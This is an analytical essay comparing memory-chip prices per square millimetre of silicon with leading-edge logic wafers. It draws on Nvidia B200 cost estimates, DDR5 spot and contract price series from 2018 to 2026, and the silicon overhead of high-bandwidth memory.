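Unlike a DRAM chip on the spot market, a processed logic die is not yet a finished product. Nvidia's B200 is convenient for comparing finished products because there are public estimates of its die area, cost and price. This Blackwell-generation processor contains two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, or about 1,600 mm² in total.

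The price comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said that a Blackwell chip would sell for "between $30,000 and $40,000", as TechRadar reported. Divided by the area of the logic:

$30,000 ÷ 1,600 mm² = $18.75 per mm²

$40,000 ÷ 1,600 mm² = $25.00 per mm²

The B200's selling price per square millimetre is 29 to 38 times the $0.654 for 1b DRAM. The chip is made on TSMC's 4NP process, which is not the company's most expensive. Epoch AI puts a 4NP wafer at $17,000, or $0.24 per square millimetre, so the B200 sells for about 80 to 100 times the wafer price per square millimetre.

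Most of the difference lies outside the logic silicon. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two logic dies at about $900 together. A $17,000 wafer with 64 dies and a 60% yield gives nearly the same result, $443 per die or $885 for two. Advanced packaging, which joins the logic and the memory on a shared base, costs $1,100. The 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory cost about $2,900 at $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI treats as most likely.

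Failed packages add about another $1,000, because the logic dies and memory in them cannot be recovered. Epoch AI puts this loss at between $420 and $1,700. The remaining few hundred dollars go on power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and tests.

The working logic silicon in a B200 costs Nvidia $900 for 1,600 mm², or about $0.56 per square millimetre. That is a little less than 1b DRAM sold for in September 2026, even though it includes the yield losses on two very large dies. If Nvidia had used N2 at the same yield, the silicon would have cost $0.98 per square millimetre.

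The other $23,600 to $33,600 of the selling price is gross profit, a margin of about 80%. Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves out research and development, software and networking, so this profit has to pay for the chip's design and the software that makes Nvidia's processors attractive. Nvidia probably earns a lower margin in practice, because most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, such as server boards with several chips, on which Epoch AI expects margins to be lower. Huang's range is also a guide to the price rather than a record of actual sales.

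Dividing the whole price by the logic area alone also overstates the processor's value per square millimetre, because the price includes a lot of memory. One way to correct for this is to subtract the part of the $6,400 that is not logic, about $5,500, from the price. That leaves $24,500 to $34,500 for 1,600 mm², or $15 to $22 per square millimetre, which is still 23 to 33 times the DRAM figure.

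The largest correction comes from counting all the silicon, including the memory. The B200's memory holds 1,536 gigabits, which would take up about 3,500 mm² at Kurnal's density for 1b DRAM. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity, so the real figure is probably nearer 10,600 mm². The processor then contains roughly 12,200 mm² of silicon and sells for $2.50 to $3.30 per square millimetre, which reduces its lead over DRAM to between four and five times.

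By any of these methods, memory chips do not cost more per square millimetre than this AI processor. It is less clear how far this applies to other logic chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, where margins per die are lower than Nvidia's.

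A 100 mm² phone processor has to sell for $65.40 to match the value per square millimetre of 1b DRAM. In the 70% case above, the silicon alone costs the designer $67, so the chip has to sell for more than that to avoid a loss. With a $22,000 wafer and a 90% yield, the silicon costs $38, and the matching price is 71% higher. The designer has to cover packaging, tests and years of design work out of the difference, so a flagship phone chip very likely sells for more than $65.40 even in this case. Apple's chips have no selling price, since Apple only sells them inside its own devices.

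### What AI-chip designers spend on logic and memory

The B200 comparison sets Nvidia's selling price against a memory maker's. Another approach is to compare the prices that Nvidia and its rivals pay their suppliers, TSMC for logic and the memory makers for memory. Each price includes the supplier's profit. The mismatch that Schräer and others criticised in Kurnal's chart remains, but both items are now parts that the same customer buys for the same product.

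Epoch AI has made such estimates for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each type of chip, it estimates the cost of high-bandwidth memory, logic dies, advanced packaging, and auxiliary parts such as the substrate and power delivery. It then multiplies these costs by the number of chips produced each quarter and adds up the spending on each component. The unit costs come from company accounts, supplier filings and analysts' reports.

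| Component | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% | 10% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Total spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Logic's share stayed at 13–14%, which implies that spending on it rose from roughly $3 billion to $7 billion. Memory's share grew at the expense of packaging and auxiliary parts.

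These percentages depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI calculates that if only the cost of memory varies within its plausible range, memory's share was 48–56% at the start of the period and 60–67% at the end. If all four costs are wrong in the directions that distort the share most, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. These ranges overlap, so the data do not strictly prove that memory's share increased. But if it did not, the estimates would have to be badly wrong in one direction in 2024 and in the opposite direction in 2025, which is hard to believe. Logic's share never exceeds 20%, even at these extremes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* adds that its annual totals are more reliable than its quarterly ones and agree with several independent estimates.

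In Nvidia's B200, the memory costs about three times as much as the logic dies but takes up more than six times the area, by the rough estimate above. The memory would therefore be the cheaper silicon per square millimetre, at the prices Epoch AI used. It still accounts for more of the spending because each processor needs so much of it. AI chips have also been getting more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and its later B300 has 288.

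The breakdown therefore does not confirm Kurnal's ranking. It also covers a different kind of DRAM from the chart and ends nine months earlier, before much of the rise in memory prices. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Somala (2026) expected memory's share to grow further in 2026 as supply stayed tight.

Logic accounts for 13% of component spending on AI chips, so a 25% increase in the price of logic dies would raise the cost of an average AI chip by about 3%. The same increase in the price of memory would raise it by about 16%. For a B200, a 25% increase would add $225 to the cost of the logic dies, which is less than 1% of what Nvidia charges for the chip.

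## A DDR5 chip at spot and contract prices

The $1.50 per gigabit in Kurnal's chart is close to the September spot price of an eTT chip, which its maker has only partly tested. Large buyers paid about twice as much for DDR5 that month. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026), a news report on South Korea's exports, gives a September contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, or $3.00 per gigabit. At that price, 1b DRAM brings in $1.31 per square millimetre, just over three times as much as an N2 wafer.

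### What a spot quote measures

DRAMeXchange publishes its spot prices in a table with one line for each type of chip. Each line gives the highest and lowest prices of the trading session, an average, and the change since the previous session. The average can differ from the midpoint of the range. On 11 March 2026, DRAMeXchange listed branded 16-gigabit DDR4 chips at $26.20 to $87.00 with an average of $77.32, far above the midpoint of $56.60. Either most of the prices it collected were near the top of the range, or it gave those prices more weight.

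On the same day, the highest price for a branded DDR5 chip was twice the lowest, while eTT prices ranged only from $20.10 to $23.30. The eTT average is therefore more precise, but it is for a cheaper product.

DRAMeXchange estimates that only 5–10% of production is sold at either price, in what 진 calls small and sporadic trades. Many of the sellers are resellers who bought the chips earlier, so if the price has risen since then, they receive the gain instead of the memory maker.

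### The gap between grades

On 21 September the eTT chip averaged $24.80. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) gives an average spot price of $60.33 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip on 27 November. It does not name the grade, but the price fits only the branded chip. An eTT chip would have had to more than double in price in under ten weeks, and the market was too weak for that. By mid-November sellers were cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, according to *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026).

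At these prices, the branded chip costs 2.4 times as much as the eTT chip. The ratio is approximate because the two prices are from different dates, but it is well above March's 1.9, so the gap has probably widened.

The gap is probably this large because the two grades have different buyers. Server makers and large PC brands need chips that the manufacturer has fully tested and guarantees. Buyers of eTT chips have to find the bad ones themselves and bear the loss, which suits companies making inexpensive memory sticks. The cost of testing cannot explain the gap. In March a branded 16-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $63.57 more than the eTT version, and no maker spends close to that on testing one memory chip.

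The AI boom has mainly increased demand from the first group. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), based on a TrendForce press release, describes suppliers giving server products priority on their advanced processes while makers of consumer devices struggle with the cost. Under those conditions, fully tested chips should rise in price faster than eTT chips.

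### The contract price, July to November

박 gives a contract price for every month from July to November. The table converts each to a price per gigabit, then uses Kurnal's density of 0.436 Gb/mm² to convert that to a value per square millimetre of 1b silicon. The last column divides this value by $0.424, the price per square millimetre of a $30,000 N2 wafer.

| 16 Gb DDR5 chip | Price in 2026 | Per gigabit | Per mm² of 1b | Ratio to N2 |
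|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurnal's assumption | $24.00 | $1.50 | $0.65 | 1.54 |
| eTT, spot, 21 September | $24.80 | $1.55 | $0.68 | 1.59 |
| Contract, July | $45.00 | $2.81 | $1.23 | 2.89 |
| Contract, August | $46.50 | $2.91 | $1.27 | 2.99 |
| Contract, September | $48.00 | $3.00 | $1.31 | 3.08 |
| Contract, October | $50.00 | $3.13 | $1.36 | 3.21 |
| Contract, November | $51.00 | $3.19 | $1.39 | 3.27 |
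| Branded, spot, 27 November | $60.33 | $3.77 | $1.64 | 3.87 |

So much depends on the contract series that its source needs checking. 박 does not say who compiled it, but DRAMeXchange very probably did. 박's article gives an October price of $30.60 for a flash storage chip. *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다* (권, 2026), which cites DRAMeXchange for memory contract prices, gives $30.61 for the same chip.

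*RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) gives a September price of over €44 for the DDR5 chip, a little over $47 at the exchange rate the article uses elsewhere. The two reports agree, but they may well have taken the number from the same source. 권's October contract price of $27.50 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip is somewhat more informative because it concerns another product. It works out at $3.44 per gigabit, so $3 per gigabit is not an unusual price for memory this autumn.

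Trade statistics provide evidence from outside the price services. 박 reports that South Korea's semiconductor exports reached $63.0 billion in November, 265% more than a year earlier. That total is consistent with a very high memory price, but it includes other chips as well as DRAM, so it cannot confirm the price of any one of them.

The contract price has kept rising, but not quickly. According to Evertiq, TrendForce forecast that prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 13–18% in the third quarter and 10–15% in the fourth. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce repeated the fourth-quarter range on 18 November. Jakobi gives 13–18% for PC DRAM in the fourth quarter, which may be a separate forecast for PC memory or the third-quarter range misdated.

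박's prices fit the lower range better. The October and November prices average $50.50, 8.6% above the third-quarter average of $46.50. A December price of $52.45 would bring the quarter's increase to 10%, but a 13% increase would require a December price of nearly $57.

### Modules for PCs and servers

Most computers use memory modules, which are small circuit boards with several DRAM chips on them. A 16-gigabyte PC module holds eight 16-gigabit chips. A 32-gigabyte server module typically holds 20 of these chips, of which 16 provide the advertised capacity and four store codes for detecting and correcting errors. Dividing the price of such a server module by its advertised capacity therefore overstates the price per gigabit by a quarter.

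The module price also covers the board, a chip that regulates power, a small chip that identifies the module to the computer, assembly, further testing, and the module maker's warranty costs and profit. Server modules have an additional chip that passes commands to the memory.

DRAMeXchange's spot quotes from March show roughly how much these extras add. A 32-gigabyte server module averaged $900. Twenty branded chips would have cost $791 at that month's spot price, which leaves $109 for everything else. The module cost $2.81 per gigabit on the board, or $1.23 per square millimetre of 1b silicon.

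The PC module, by contrast, averaged $240, or $1.88 per gigabit and $0.82 per square millimetre, when eight branded chips would have cost $317. Module makers would have lost money using branded chips at those prices, so they must have been using cheaper ones; eight eTT chips, for example, cost $169.

Retail prices in early December follow the same pattern. Jakobi reports that the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits in American shops cost $430 to $440 after discounts and before tax. That is about $1.70 per gigabit for a finished product, little more than half of November's contract price for chips alone. The 16 chips in such a kit would cost $816 at the contract price, but $397 at September's eTT price. Some sellers may have bought their stock before prices rose, but the retail price still suggests that Kurnal's $1.50 is realistic for the chips in inexpensive memory sticks.

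It is much too low for the rest of the market. At the contract prices above, the chips for a 16-gigabyte PC module would cost $384 in September and $408 in November. The chips for a 32-gigabyte server module would cost $960 and $1,020, not counting the other parts.

### Do contract prices widen the lead over TSMC?

진 suggested in September that memory makers might be further ahead of TSMC than the chart implied. The argument, which the article attributes to market experts, was that confidential contract prices had been strong and the spot price did not yet reflect this. This is weak evidence without the actual price level, but 박's figures provide it and support the conclusion. The September ratio to N2 is 3.08 at the contract price, compared with Kurnal's 1.54.

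The explanation needs correcting, though. The chart's DRAM figure is low because it matches the price of a cheap grade, and the choice between spot and contract prices matters much less. In November the branded chip cost 18% more on the spot market than on contract, so if Kurnal had used a spot price for branded chips, the result would probably have been higher than at the contract price.

Nor do the sales that makers really do conduct on the spot market change the picture. Suppose a maker sold 10% of its chips at September's eTT price and the other 90% on contract:

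0.10 × $24.80 + 0.90 × $48.00 = $45.68 per chip

That is still 2.93 times the N2 figure.

Long-term agreements with strategic customers are a more serious reason for caution, because they now cover a large part of production and DRAMeXchange's contract prices exclude them. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027–2028 capacity to such agreements, according to 권. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) cites their price caps as one reason for the smaller price increases expected in the fourth quarter. Evertiq also expects some suppliers' prices to lag behind the market because of their agreed terms.

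The terms also differ between makers. 이 (2026), in *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'*, highlights advance payments at Samsung and market-linked prices at SK hynix. Prices under a market-linked agreement should follow the published price fairly closely, while capped prices can fall well behind when the market rises this fast. A maker's average DDR5 price is therefore likely to be somewhat below $48.

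The result would change only if the average price paid were below $15.57 per chip, the break-even price against a $30,000 N2 wafer. That is 68% less than the September contract price. An average discount of a third, which would be unusually large in a shortage, would leave the price at $32 and the ratio at about 2.1.

### Losses on the DRAM wafer

All these ratios are calculated as if the wafer's whole area were saleable memory, which would make a wafer worth about $46,200 at Kurnal's price. The next table gives the revenue per wafer based on the 1,816 whole dies that fit on it, using three illustrative yields, Kurnal's price and two of the contract prices.

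| Yield | Working chips | Revenue at $24 (Kurnal) | Revenue at $48 (September contract) | Revenue at $51 (November contract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,634 | $39,200 | $78,400 | $83,300 |
| 80% | 1,453 | $34,900 | $69,700 | $74,100 |
| 70% | 1,271 | $30,500 | $61,000 | $64,800 |

At Kurnal's price, losing 35% of the wafer's area would erase the lead over N2. The rim already accounts for about 6%, so the break-even yield is 69%. Cutting lanes 0.075 mm wide would increase the area each die needs by about 2.5% and raise the break-even yield to around 70%.

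By the simple yield formula, a 69% yield on a 36.7 mm² die implies about one defect per square centimetre, ten times the density in the earlier examples. At that earlier density, 96% of the dies would work. If spare rows and columns were used to repair some dies, the implied defect density would be even higher. A process might have that many defects in the first months of a new generation, but 1b is no longer new.

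At the September contract price, the maker could lose 68% of the area, and the break-even yield falls to 34%. No maker would run a process in volume for long if two in three dies failed. Yield is therefore a weak objection to a ratio of 3, though it is a real objection to the ratio of 1.54.

### The ratio in early December

At the November contract price of $51, the latest in 박's series, 1b DRAM is worth 3.27 times as much per square millimetre as a $30,000 N2 wafer. If TSMC's prices rose 10% in 2026, to $33,000, the ratio is 2.98. It falls to 2.30 at $42,800, the upper limit for 2027 if all the reported increases apply. After losses at the rim and a 90% yield, a DRAM wafer brings in $83,300 at the contract price, nearly twice that upper limit.

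At the contract price, a large buyer paid $1.39 per square millimetre for 1b DRAM in November, more than working N2 silicon costs in all but one of the cases worked out earlier. N2 costs about $0.67 per square millimetre in a 100 mm² die at a 70% yield, and $0.98 in an 800 mm² die at 60%. The exception is the 800 mm² die at a 40% yield, which costs $1.46.

At the November contract price for 1b DRAM, Nvidia's B200 still sells for 13 to 18 times as much per square millimetre of logic as the memory does, compared with 29 to 38 times at the chart's price. A 100 mm² phone processor would have to sell for $139 to match the memory, compared with $65.40 at the chart's price. Flagship phone processors may still sell for that much, but $139 would be hard to reach for cheaper ones.

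Spot prices were falling as December began, while contract prices were still rising each month. 권 reports that the branded DDR5 chip was down 0.71% on 27 November, and 서 describes the weakness as greatest in DDR4. Contract prices rose only 2% from October to November, half the increase of the month before. 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reports that DRAM prices set a record for the tenth consecutive month and that some buyers, including Chinese companies, were putting off purchases because of the price.

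A falling spot price can be an early sign of lower contract prices, since buyers who can get chips more cheaply on the spot market have less reason to accept a contract increase. But in late November the branded chip still cost $9 more on the spot market than on contract. The contract price would have to fall 69% from its November level for 1b DRAM to match the value per square millimetre of a $30,000 N2 wafer.

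## The same calculation for 2018, 2025 and early 2026

DRAM had passed leading-edge logic before September 2026. Branded DDR5 chips passed the N2 figure in November 2025, about ten months before Kurnal's chart. Ordinary DDR4 had probably passed TSMC's newest process once, in 2018.

### The boom of 2018

The standard memory chip of 2018 was an 8-gigabit DDR4. Financial News (2025) reports that its contract price passed $7 in October 2025 for the first time since December 2018, so it was still above $7 in December 2018. The 2018 peak was probably higher, because Patel and colleagues describe a market already turning towards oversupply late that year.

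At $7 for 8 gigabits, DRAM cost $0.875 per gigabit. TSMC's newest process was then its 7-nanometre one, for which Graening and colleagues assume $0.13 per square millimetre, or about $9,200 per wafer. The newest DRAM generation was 1y, for which Kurnal's chart gives a density:

$0.875 × 0.219 Gb/mm² = $0.192 per mm²

$0.192 ÷ $0.13 = 1.47

That overstates the value per square millimetre of DRAM at the time, because 1y had barely entered production and most chips came from the previous generation, 1x, or older ones. Kurnal's chart has no density for 1x. If the step from 1x to 1y was as large as the 25% step from 1y to 1z, 1x had about 0.176 Gb/mm². Its value would then be $0.154 per square millimetre and the ratio 1.18.

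Losses at the wafer's edge and from faulty dies lower both ratios. An 8-gigabit die on 1y has almost the same area as a 16-gigabit die on 1b, so the earlier estimate for 1b, a loss of about 15% of revenue, applies here too. That loss lowers the ratios to 1.25 for 1y and 1.00 for 1x.

The wafer price is the least certain input. Graening and colleagues published their figure in 2025, when the 7-nanometre process was about seven years old, and TSMC may have charged more when it was new. Before any losses, a 7-nanometre wafer would have needed to cost about $13,500 to match 1y DRAM and $10,900 to match 1x. So in December 2018 the best DRAM was probably worth more per square millimetre than logic made on TSMC's newest process, and most other DRAM was worth roughly the same. DRAM's lead was much larger in September 2026, when the ratio at contract prices was 3.08.

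### How far prices fell

The 2018 lead did not last. The contract price dropped below $7 in January 2019, and oversupply pushed it down further during that year. Jeong, in *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'*, gives $4.10 for August 2021, after increases of 5% that January, 26.67% in April and 7.89% in July. Undoing those three increases gives the price at the end of 2020:

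$4.10 ÷ (1.05 × 1.2667 × 1.0789) = $2.86

That is at least 59% less than two years earlier. The break-even price for 1y against 7 nanometres was $4.75, so at $2.86 the DRAM was worth 60% as much per square millimetre as the logic. A fall of this size was normal for the industry. Prices fell by more than 60% after the boom of the early 1990s, according to Patel and colleagues, who note that booms have tended to turn into slumps within one or two years.

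Memory prices rose again during the pandemic, but DRAM was still worth less per square millimetre than leading-edge logic. At the August 2021 price of $4.10, 1z DRAM was worth $0.14 per square millimetre. A 5-nanometre logic wafer at $15,000, the price Tom's Hardware later gave, was worth $0.21 per square millimetre.

Two years later, DRAM was worth much less per square millimetre than N3 logic. Asia Economy's *DRAM Prices Fall in August... DDR5 Expected to Rise in Q4* reports a DDR4 price of $1.30 for August 2023, which made 1z silicon worth about 4 cents per square millimetre, less than a sixth of the N3 figure. DDR5 cost more, at $15.30 for an 8-gigabyte PC module. That is equivalent to $3.83 per 16-gigabit chip, and at that price even 1b silicon would have been worth only 37% as much as N3.

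### DDR5 from mid-2025 to August 2026

DDR4 prices recovered first. Asia Economy's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July* gives a contract price of $3.90 for July 2025, after four monthly increases of between 22% and 50%. Working backwards from those increases gives $1.35 for March, so the price nearly tripled in four months. DDR5 spot prices were still falling slightly that summer, and TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025) for 3 September describes DRAM spot prices as generally steady through August.

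The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip then rose from $7–8 in September to $13 some weeks later, according to TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%*. TweakTown calls these contract prices for 16 gigabytes, but they fit only a 16-gigabit chip. Wccftech's *DRAM prices have risen by a whopping 172% this year alone* puts the spot price at a record $15.50, almost double the price a month earlier. This was seven cents below the $15.57 at which 1b silicon matches an N2 wafer.

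TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025) reports that by 19 November the spot price had risen 307% since the start of September. The article gives no price in dollars, but the chip would have stayed under the N2 break-even only if it had started below $3.83, and it clearly cost more than that. Laptop module prices give an estimate of the starting price. Financial News reports an October contract price of $59 for a DDR5 module, up 25.5% from September. It describes the module as 16-gigabit, but the price makes sense only for 16 gigabytes, or eight chips. The September price was therefore about $47, or $5.88 per chip. If spot chips cost about the same at the start of September, they had reached roughly $24 by 19 November, the price Kurnal assumed ten months later.

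The table converts the available prices with the same 1b density and wafer prices as Kurnal's chart. The break-even price against N3 is $10.38.

| Date | 16 Gb DDR5 chip | Value per mm² of 1b | Ratio to N3 | Ratio to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $7–8 | $0.19–0.22 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.45–0.51 |
| Autumn 2025, a record at the time | $15.50 | $0.42 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 19 November 2025 (estimate) | about $24 | $0.65 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
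| January 2026 | $36.30 | $0.99 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| February 2026 | $39.00 | $1.06 | 3.76 | 2.50 |
| 11 March 2026, branded | $39.57 | $1.08 | 3.81 | 2.54 |
| 11 March 2026, eTT | $21.15 | $0.58 | 2.04 | 1.36 |
| Around 1 April 2026 | $37.20 | $1.01 | 3.58 | 2.39 |
| 5 August 2026, Shenzhen market | $40.00 | $1.09 | 3.85 | 2.57 |

The February price comes from 3DTested's *Memory spot prices climbed again in February*, and the January price is calculated from the 7.4% monthly increase reported there. Both are close to the branded price DRAMeXchange quoted in March, so the 2026 rows, apart from eTT, very probably describe fully tested chips. The late-2025 prices probably do too.

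Branded DDR5 therefore passed N3 in October or early November 2025 and N2 by the middle of November. The two crossings came close together because the price almost doubled in a month, from about $8 to $15.50. At that rate, it would rise from $10.38 to $15.57 in less than three weeks.

The date for eTT chips is less certain. They were above both break-even prices by 11 March, more than six months before the chart. In March an eTT chip cost 53% as much as a branded one. If that proportion also held in the autumn, eTT chips would have passed the N2 break-even around December 2025, when branded ones cost about $29.

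Customs data give a rough check on the starting point. South Korea's DRAM exports, excluding modules, sold for $92,183 per kilogram in the first 20 days of August 2026, 401% more than a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *South Korea’s DRAM Prices Reportedly Soar 12.5-Fold in 3 Years, Outpacing Gold* (2026). At the August contract price, 1b silicon was worth $1.27 per square millimetre. Dividing that by 5.01 gives $0.25 for August 2025, a little below N3. The exports cover many kinds of DRAM, and some of the increase reflects denser chips, so the 2025 figure may have been somewhat higher. The estimate would have to be 67% higher to reach N2.

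### A jump, a pause and a second climb

The spot price rose by an average of about 13% a week from the start of September to 19 November 2025, but hardly changed between January and early April 2026. It fell by about 5% in the month before Tom's Hardware published *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall*, which reports the $37.20 price. After that fall, 1b was still worth 2.4 times as much as N2 per square millimetre, and the chip's price would have had to drop another 58% to break even.

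Prices began rising again in the spring. DRAMeXchange's *Daily Express* (2026) for 14 May reports that suppliers were frequently raising their quotes for branded DDR5, and Han's *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026) reported in July that spot prices were still climbing. The $40 in the last row of the table is a quote from Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, where the chip had cost $35 a week earlier, according to TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026). It belongs to a different series from DRAMeXchange's, whose branded price was probably higher by then, since it was $60.33 in late November. By 2 September demand for branded DDR5 had slowed, but firm quotes from the memory makers kept prices high, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026).

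Older memory also rose in price, which changes Kurnal's result for 1z. At the DDR5 price, 1z was worth slightly less per square millimetre than N2, but it is used mainly for DDR4 and phone memory. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip on 1z needs to sell for $12.44 to match N2. TrendForce's average spot price for that chip rose from $12.18 on 12 November 2025 to $12.76 on 18 November, so it passed N2 at nearly the same time as DDR5 did. On 1 September 2026 the price was $44.54, which values 1z silicon at $1.52 per square millimetre, 3.6 times as much as N2.

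Only branded DDR4 was worth that much. On 14 May the branded chip averaged $32.00, while the eTT version averaged $5.05, or $0.17 per square millimetre of 1z silicon. Whether DDR4 silicon is worth more or less than TSMC's depends on the chip's grade.

### When contract prices crossed

TrendForce warned in November 2025 that the spot market was not the best guide to current prices and recommended watching contract prices, which rose later. The $59 laptop module of October works out at $7.38 per chip, or $0.20 per square millimetre of 1b, when spot chips were already close to or past the N3 break-even.

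One can estimate the next few quarters by working backwards. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $46.50 in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM are increases of 13–18% in that quarter, 58–63% in the second and 90–95% in the first. Removing them one at a time gives:

| Quarter | Estimated contract price | Ratio to N3 | Ratio to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
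| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $12–14 | 1.2–1.3 | 0.8–0.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $24–26 | 2.3–2.5 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $39–41 | 3.8–4.0 | 2.5–2.6 |

On this estimate, contract prices passed N3 late in 2025 and N2 around the turn of the year. TrendForce's server figures give the same date. They include a projected rise of 270% over 2026, so November's $51 implies about $14 at the end of 2025. Both calculations apply percentages for a group of products to a single chip, and some of those percentages were forecasts, so the dates could easily be a month or two out. The crossing may have come as early as December. In 3DTested's *The RAM pricing crisis has only just started, Team Group GM warns*, the head of a large module maker says contract prices for some kinds of memory rose 80–100% that month.

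The prices makers received may have lagged further. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that average selling prices in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the highest scenario analysts had modelled, with some products up nearly 100% on the year before. The contract estimate implies a much larger rise. Prices fixed in older agreements could explain the difference, or the figure may describe the rise over a single quarter, which would match TrendForce's 90–95%.

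### How much a fixed wafer price matters

All the 2025 and 2026 ratios use a single N2 price of $30,000, although reported prices range from $22,000 to $33,000. The break-even price of a chip is $11.42 at $22,000 and $17.13 at $33,000. The choice of price hardly changes the date when branded DDR5 crossed the break-even, because DDR5 was rising so fast that a break-even 10% higher would have delayed the crossing by about a week. At $42,800, the upper limit for 2027, the break-even is $22.21. Branded chips had passed that by January 2026 at the latest, but eTT chips were still below it in March, at $21.15.

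N2 was also still very new in autumn 2025, and N3 was the best TSMC process most customers could buy in quantity. It is therefore equally reasonable to say that DRAM overtook the leading edge at the October crossing.

Over longer periods a fixed wafer price gives the wrong answer. Measured against a $30,000 wafer, the 1y DRAM of December 2018 would be worth only 0.45 times as much as logic, although it was probably worth more than the best logic process then on sale. From 7 nanometres to N2, the price of logic silicon per square millimetre more than tripled, while DRAM density only doubled from 1y to 1b. The memory price needed to match the newest logic therefore rose from about $0.59 to $0.97 per gigabit. DDR4 at $7 was enough to match it in 2018, but when DDR4 returned to that price in October 2025, 1z silicon was worth only 84% as much as N3 and 56% as much as N2.

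## High-bandwidth memory for AI processors

Kurnal's chart values DRAM at the price of DDR5, but the memory beside an AI processor is HBM, which Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make in the same fabs. Although AI companies compete hard for HBM, in 2026 it earned much less per square millimetre than DDR5, and probably less than TSMC charged for an N3 wafer. HBM takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabit as DDR5. Makers and buyers also negotiate its price a year at a time, so its price missed most of the rise in DDR5 prices.

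### Where the extra silicon goes

One HBM3E die supplies 256 gigabytes of data per second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. The extra speed comes from reading many banks, sections of the die that work independently, at once. A DDR5 die has 32 banks and an HBM4 die has 256. Running so many banks in parallel takes more data paths and power wiring, which use up area without storing data.

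The stack's vertical connections, through-silicon vias (TSVs), also take up space. Every DRAM layer except the top one needs them to carry data and power to the layers above. Delivering power is particularly difficult because voltage drops on the way up. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that SK hynix increased the number of TSVs almost sixfold in HBM3E to reduce this drop.

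They also give densities for two real SK hynix products. DDR4 on the 1z process stores 0.296 Gb/mm², and HBM3 stores 0.16. At those densities, 16 gigabits take up 54 mm² as DDR4 and 100 mm² as HBM3, or 1.85 times as much. (The DDR4 density is 8% above Kurnal's for 1z, which is some independent support for the chart.)

A base die sits under the DRAM layers and passes signals between the stack and the processor. If it is as large as each DRAM layer, it adds an eighth to the silicon area of an 8-layer stack and a twelfth to that of a 12-layer stack.

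Makers also lose some HBM to manufacturing failures. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks will work, and each failure can waste a whole stack of good dies. Patel and colleagues think makers lose even more earlier, while processing the wafers. In 2024 TrendForce put TSV yields for HBM3E at only 40–60%. These have presumably improved since, but Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that HBM yields were still well below those of ordinary DRAM.

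### Three times, or four?

Micron's factor of three comes from comparing HBM3E with DDR5. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, said at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August 2026 that the gap was "definitely not getting better" with newer parts. Each generation has faster connections, more banks, taller stacks and larger dies, and Micron is unwilling to give up performance to save silicon. TrendForce likewise expected HBM4's additional data connections to enlarge the die (*HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, 2025).

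TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) also gives a factor of three. TrendForce gave a range of three to four at an event in Seoul on 18 November, according to 장's *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* (2026).

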